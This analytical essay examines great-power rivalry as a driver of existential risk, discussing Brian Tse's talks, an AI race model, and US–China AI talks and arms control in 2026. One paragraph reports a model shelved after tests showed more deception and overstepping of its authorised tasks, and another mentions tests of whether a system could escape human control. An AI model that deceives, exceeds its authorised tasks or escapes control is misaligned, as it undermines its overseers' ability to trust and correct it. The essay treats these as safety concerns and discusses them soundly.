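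Ord used the same idea in *The Precipice* and reached a larger number. He asked readers how much less existential risk they would expect if they learned that the great powers would not fight in the next hundred years. He put the total risk at one in six and thought about a tenth of it would disappear. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* gives this as "more than a percentage point" of risk, which is over ten times his figure for nuclear war itself.

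Ord's question probably exaggerates the effect of war, though it makes the idea vivid. If you learn that a century will be peaceful, you also learn that its governments got on well, and such governments would probably have handled AI and pandemics better anyway. Doctors faced the same difficulty when studying the effects of tobacco, and overcame it by following large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. But there is only one world to observe, so every figure for the effect of war on other risks is a judgement, including those in the example above.

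### The race to build AI

Advanced AI was Tse's main example of an indirect danger. In his account, rivalry speeds up development, then states accept more risk to be first, and finally developers give up safety work to save time.

The Cold War supports the first step. According to 80,000 Hours, the world had 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986, though the superpowers never fought each other directly.

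For the second step, Tse relied on India's nuclear programme after its 1962 war with China, but the programme moved more slowly than he implied. India founded its Atomic Energy Commission in 1948 and had begun work on a plant to extract plutonium before the war. After the defeat, some opposition politicians demanded a bomb, but Nehru, the prime minister, refused. The government approved early work on a nuclear explosive only after China tested its own bomb in October 1964, and India's first test came in 1974, twelve years after the war. In *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), George Perkovich gives great weight to the ambitions of Indian scientists and the wish for national prestige, as well as to fear of China. Rivalry with China clearly mattered, but this history is poor evidence that the war made India rush to build a bomb.

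The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better precedent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but kept developing them for decades to gain a military advantage. 80,000 Hours recounts that accidental releases killed dozens of people and could have started a pandemic, even though the superpowers were not at war.

For the third step, Tse's best example comes from a talk he gave in 2019 on AI cooperation between China and the West. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Tse said that the car had detected her early enough to stop, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because its oversensitivity might make them look bad beside their competitors. According to US accident investigators, Uber said it had disabled the braking to reduce erratic driving. Both explanations can be true, since a car that brakes for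 no reason makes a bad impression. But Uber was competing with other companies, and no government was pressing it to move faster.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the mechanism into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise everyone loses everything. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

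Suppose that two teams know each other's ability, that one leads by d, and that e measures the enmity between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it, or cut its own safety to just below s − d and win, which is worth about s − d. Winning this way is worth more whenever s is greater than d/e, so d/e is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety to 0.4. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities.

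The model shows how sensible people could race into a disaster they all want to avoid. But it leaves out a lot. It has only one race with one prize, and safety always slows a team down, although in practice an unreliable AI may also be a bad product.

### Who is racing whom?

Some researchers deny that the United States and China are in an AI race. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, pointed out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI made up less than 1% of the American defence budget, far too little for an arms race. He still worried that fear of a rival might lead armed forces to field unsafe systems. ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superhuman AI. In 2019 Tse thought China was "nowhere near the U.S." in overall ability and that its companies cared more about products and quick profits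 than about ambitious research.

The gap has since shrunk, and by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. American leaders talk as if there were a race, though the smaller gap doesn't prove that China's leaders want one. 80,000 Hours quotes Donald Trump as saying that "we have to take the lead over China", and his government called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Even if only one side believes there is a race, that belief may cause harm if it leads that side to take risks.

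Others see mainly a race between companies, most of them American. When OpenAI revised its safety rules in April 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions for doing so, including announcing the change publicly. This policy is close to the third step of Tse's mechanism, and the competitor need not be Chinese. If the race is mainly between companies, much of the danger would remain even if the great powers were at peace.

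Competition doesn't always override safety, however. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether an AI behaves as its makers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Shelving it would be surprising in a simple race to the bottom, and OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But the delay was short, because OpenAI brought out a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The case shows that a company will accept a short delay for safety, but not what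 it would do if the delay meant losing first place.

A third group thinks slowing down is the greater danger. At a Paris summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The idea predates the current rivalry. Some participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey wanted crash programmes to make sure new technologies ended up "in the right hands". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more carefully in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a large American lead would leave time to make AI safe.

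The model partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a larger lead allows more safety. But if trying to get ahead doubles both the lead and the enmity, safety does not improve. And a state that expects to fall far behind may prefer to attack early, as 80,000 Hours warns. So whether hurrying helps depends on how the rival reacts, which advocates of a bigger lead tend to say little about.

### The other technologies

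Tse discussed four more technologies, mostly as causes of conflict. States might compete for the resources of the moon and asteroids. One country might cool the planet without its neighbours' consent. Nanotechnological weapons could allow precise attacks and leave each side unsure of the other's strength. He thought they might be more destabilising than nuclear weapons. Large-scale gene editing might make countries fear falling behind in talent.

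A month after the London talk, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Scientists around the world and the Chinese authorities were appalled, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The affair did not set governments against each other. But one scientist's experiment is only weak evidence against Tse's fear about gene editing, because a state programme to edit the genes of thousands might still cause such a conflict.

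The arithmetic supports the forum commenter who thought AI and biological weapons far more dangerous than space mining or gene editing. If quarrels over asteroids added one percentage point to the chance of a great-power war, the numbers in the earlier example imply that they would add less than 0.02% to the chance of catastrophe. AI and engineered diseases can also make war more likely, but they could cause a catastrophe without one. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk from AI at 10% over a century and from engineered pandemics at about 3%. Even if both estimates were ten times too high, these risks would far exceed the risk from quarrels over asteroids. Nanotechnological weapons are harder to dismiss, because they too could kill people directly. The respondents in Oxford ranked them level with AI in 2008, but nobody has built one since.

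## Can the risk be reduced, and by whom?

Keeping the peace would remove only part of the risk. Tse divides interventions into broad ones, which weaken the rivalry and so help against everything it makes more likely, and specific ones, which reduce particular dangers without changing the rivalry. In the earlier example, where future weapons carried a total risk of just under 1%, halving the chance of a great-power war would cut that risk by about 0.3 percentage points, while halving the chance that the weapons, once used, cause a catastrophe would cut it by nearly 0.5. But the example covers only one kind of danger, and a broad intervention could help against several.

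### Large budgets and small gaps

Neglect matters because the same sum makes more difference in a small field. An extra million dollars increases funding by 0.002% in a $50 billion field and by 2% in a $50 million field. Tse presumed that only a fraction of the large American budget for nuclear security goes to safety, control and detection. He gave the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute as an example of research independent of national interests.

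His case about nuclear weapons has grown stronger, because the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. His claim about emerging technologies is less true now, at least for AI, which the American and Chinese presidents discussed at their summits in 2026. Scholars of international relations probably still give little attention to space mining, but it is also among the least dangerous of the technologies he named.

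### Talking to enemies

Tse gave a Cold War example of dialogue. He said that five great powers, which he listed as Japan, France, Germany, the UK and the US, had decided that peace was desirable, and that after the Cuban Missile Crisis they "basically resolved the dispute" at the United Nations and in other forums.

Tse's account of the Cuban missile crisis is wrong. The dispute was between the United States and the Soviet Union, but his list leaves out the Soviet Union, and the five countries he named were all on the same side. The UN did help when its acting secretary-general, U Thant, appealed to both governments to hold back. This gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a way to stop his ships without seeming to obey Washington. But the two governments made the settlement themselves, in letters and at a secret meeting between Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador. The Soviet Union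 withdrew its missiles from Cuba. In return, the United States publicly promised not to invade the island and privately promised to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

The real history is more encouraging than Tse's version. He doubted that dialogue helps when interests don't already align, and the example of the five allies could hardly resolve that doubt, because their interests mostly aligned. Washington and Moscow agreed on very little, but neither wanted a nuclear war, and that was enough for a bargain. In 1963 they set up a hotline, because some messages during the crisis had taken many hours to arrive, and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

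Tse named the right countries when he told the story in his 2019 talk on AI. He said Kennedy's call for a world "safe for diversity", in which the two systems could compete peacefully, eventually led to détente, the easing of tension during the Cold War. But the secret Soviet biological weapons programme grew during détente, so a warmer relationship did not remove that particular danger.

### Trade and what leaders expect of it

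Tse took his doubt about trade from Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), which argues that leaders care less about how much their country trades now than about how much they expect it to trade in future. To illustrate, if trade brings a benefit B while it lasts, losing it costs C, and leaders expect it to last with probability p, then they value the relationship at pB − (1 − p)C. With B at 10 and C at 20, that is 7 when p is 0.9 and −8 when p is 0.4. Doubling the trade doubles both figures. More trade therefore gives a state more reason to keep the peace if it expects the trade to last, but more reason to fight before its supplies run out if it expects to be cut off.

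Japan in 1941 is one of Copeland's main cases. Japan depended on American oil. The United States cut off the supply that summer, and Japan attacked in December while it still had reserves.

Trade between the United States and China in 2026 gave leaders little reason for confidence. The governments agreed in September to extend their trade truce by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), and it now runs until January 10, 2027. On November 16, three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "paucity of orders" from China even for a chip it may still buy under licence, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own.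 China would also have reason to build its own chips if it expected to lose access to American ones. With greater self-sufficiency, a future embargo would do less damage, which in Copeland's terms removes one motive for war, but both countries would also have less to lose by fighting.

### Arms control and accidents

Tse's main example of arms control was the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. It was too new to judge when he spoke in 2018, but it came into force in January 2021, and more than seventy states have joined it. None of them has nuclear weapons, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful to own, as earlier treaties did for landmines. Some banks and pension funds now refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons. Such pressure probably works best in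 democracies, which limits its effect on Russia and China.

Older agreements have fared worse. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *The Straits Times* reported that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin ended a three-way summit in November with nonbinding calls for fewer nuclear weapons.

During questions, Tse said experts considered accidental use of nuclear weapons a bigger danger than deliberate use. He suggested two more modest measures, better detection systems and more reliable reporting. A state can improve its own radar without anyone's agreement, and its enemies benefit too, because they are less likely to be attacked by mistake. Tse also mentioned the campaign to take missiles off hair-trigger alert, which is harder because each side fears being the only one to do it.

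### Laboratories before governments

When asked about the UN, Tse said he was "a little bit skeptical". He thought its bureaucracy was too slow for AI. He also said that states had driven the development of nuclear and biological weapons, while private firms would play a large part in AI and perhaps in space mining and gene editing. He preferred links between firms, between laboratories, and between researchers who could meet and agree on principles.

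His model was the 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They could write good rules quickly because they understood the work. But the American government enforced the rules, by turning much of the agreement into guidelines that scientists had to follow to get its research grants. The principles that AI researchers agreed on at Asilomar in 2017 have had no comparable enforcement.

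Tse thought the world might need stronger global governance and more widespread surveillance to control synthetic biology, but he also warned of permanent worldwide totalitarianism. An authority that can find and stop anyone making a dangerous virus can probably find and stop an opposition party too. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that rival states help to undermine tyrannies by showing their subjects a better life, and a world government would have no rivals. On this view, a divided world lowers the risk of permanent totalitarianism but adds to other existential risks. Tse said he was unsure how these risks balanced out.

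### Do effective altruists have an advantage?

Tse thought effective altruists suited to this work, partly because they care more about humanity as a whole than about any one nation. This is probably an advantage in choosing research questions, but it may not be in diplomacy. An unofficial envoy is useful mainly when officials at home listen to him, and they may not trust someone who says he has no special loyalty to their country. Many specialists in international relations also have advantages that the movement mostly lacked in 2018, such as fluent Chinese or Russian, years in government and friends in foreign ministries. Because most of the movement's money and members are in the West, it may seem less neutral to people in Beijing than to its own members.

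His career advice partly answers this objection, since it included the civil service and think tanks as well as the movement's own organisations. His example of a movement organisation, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. Tse's own career is better evidence for his claim, because he knew China and the Chinese language and used the movement's ideas in a place where few of its members could work.

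### Tse's own attempt

Tse soon applied his preference for laboratories to AI. In his Puerto Rico slides, he proposed joint research on safety, industry alliances, an international community of AI researchers, and common ground between Chinese and Western ethical principles. He listed "Track II dialogue in AGI safety" only as a topic for further research. He suggested building on partnerships between the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two Chinese companies, SenseTime and iFlytek, and on Baidu's membership of the Partnership on AI, an alliance of mostly American companies and non-profits.

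These links soon broke down. In October 2019 the United States put SenseTime and iFlytek on a trade blacklist over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. MIT ended its partnership with iFlytek in 2020, and Baidu left the alliance the same year. Laboratories had seemed able to cooperate without waiting for slow and suspicious governments, but governments could still end that cooperation.

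In his 2019 talk, Tse divided the dangers of AI into accidents, misuse and racing. He proposed that laboratories share tests of how safely their systems behave, and that international bodies set technical standards, to reduce the risk of accidents. His precedent for addressing misuse was FIRST, a forum where computer security teams in many countries warn each other of attacks. FIRST had American and Chinese members, but in September 2019 it suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export rules.

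Racing was the hardest of the three. Tse considered a norm like China's 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but asked how anyone could verify that a country had not used a certain kind of AI. He put more hope in common knowledge, meaning that each side understands the danger and knows that the other does too. Chinese and American leaders already talked about the Thucydides Trap, and he wanted them to recognise the race for AI as a similar trap, "the Bostrom Trap", named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

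Tse's most ambitious proposal was that leading laboratories copy a promise in the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. He called this "an incredible public commitment". The promise would end a race if everyone kept it, but OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify, and a Chinese laboratory would have trouble passing an American company's test of values. In November 2026 OpenAI was still releasing models to compete with its rivals.

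Concordia AI, the organisation Tse later founded, advises Chinese AI developers and policymakers on safety and explains Chinese safety work to foreigners. In 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In a *Time* essay that August, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse argued that Americans were wrong to use China's supposed indifference to AI safety as an excuse for their own. He also asked much more of governments than he had in his London talk, calling for hotlines between the two countries' top AI officials.

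### Does China mean the same thing by safety?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Tse's slides listed the distinction between the two among the short-term challenges. China's rules for chatbots require them to uphold "core socialist values", which is unrelated to keeping an AI under human control. Developers also rarely published safety reports until recently. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases, only 3.6% of which came with one.

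As evidence of change, she also notes that Tencent published an 81-page report on its latest model, including independent tests for severe risks, and that DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether one of its systems could escape human control. A September 2026 government policy document added loss of control to its list of dangers. Thorbecke thinks the Communist Party has its own reason to worry, since runaway AI could threaten its grip on power. People can welcome the precautions even if they dislike that motive.

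A second suspicion is that China gains more from holding talks than from their results. Chinese officials used an earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, to complain about American technology restrictions. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits that year while Xi had strengthened his position. But talks can inform both sides. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

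Chinese critics have the opposite worry, that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and for cooperation with China to achieve it. He also wanted to slow China's progress and keep the restrictions on chips. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the state-run *Global Times* called this a "Cold War playbook". The complaint has some merit, because a country that is behind has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it there. But it concerns the terms of a slowdown, and much cooperation on safety doesn't require one.

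University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) holds that the United States can benefit from cooperation without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. The Cold War hotline is a good precedent. It worked between enemies because neither wanted to start a war by mistake.

### The talks of 2026

The two governments tested this idea in the autumn of 2026, during a dispute over AI. In September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China replied that the United States wanted a monopoly. Officials still held a first dialogue on AI that month as part of their regular trade talks, as China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, when Xi visited Washington, the governments agreed to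 hold another round in November, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

They left the difficult details for later. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested that the November round might define a "major risk" and settle which incidents each side must report and how quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of November 17, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

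Thorbecke, writing on December 1, says only that AI talks "were supposed to take place" beside the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, so it is unclear whether officials held the promised round. The results she reports come from the leaders and their staff. China's official account had one line about preventing risks and keeping AI under human control. Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own, which Thorbecke called "the lowest imaginable bar". This agreement goes further than the one Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it has the problem Tse raised in 2019, because neither country can easily check whether a human made a decision in the other's command post.

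These events only weakly support the case for narrow cooperation. The governments agreed to a channel while they were quarrelling over chips and distillation, so they did not need to trust each other first. But an agreement to talk commits a government to little, and a channel works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

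The channel also runs between governments, the route Tse stressed least in 2018. China still wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), so the institution Tse doubted has a powerful supporter. But his point about private firms is still a good one, because companies own most of the leading models and a government can warn its rival about an accident only if it knows the accident happened.
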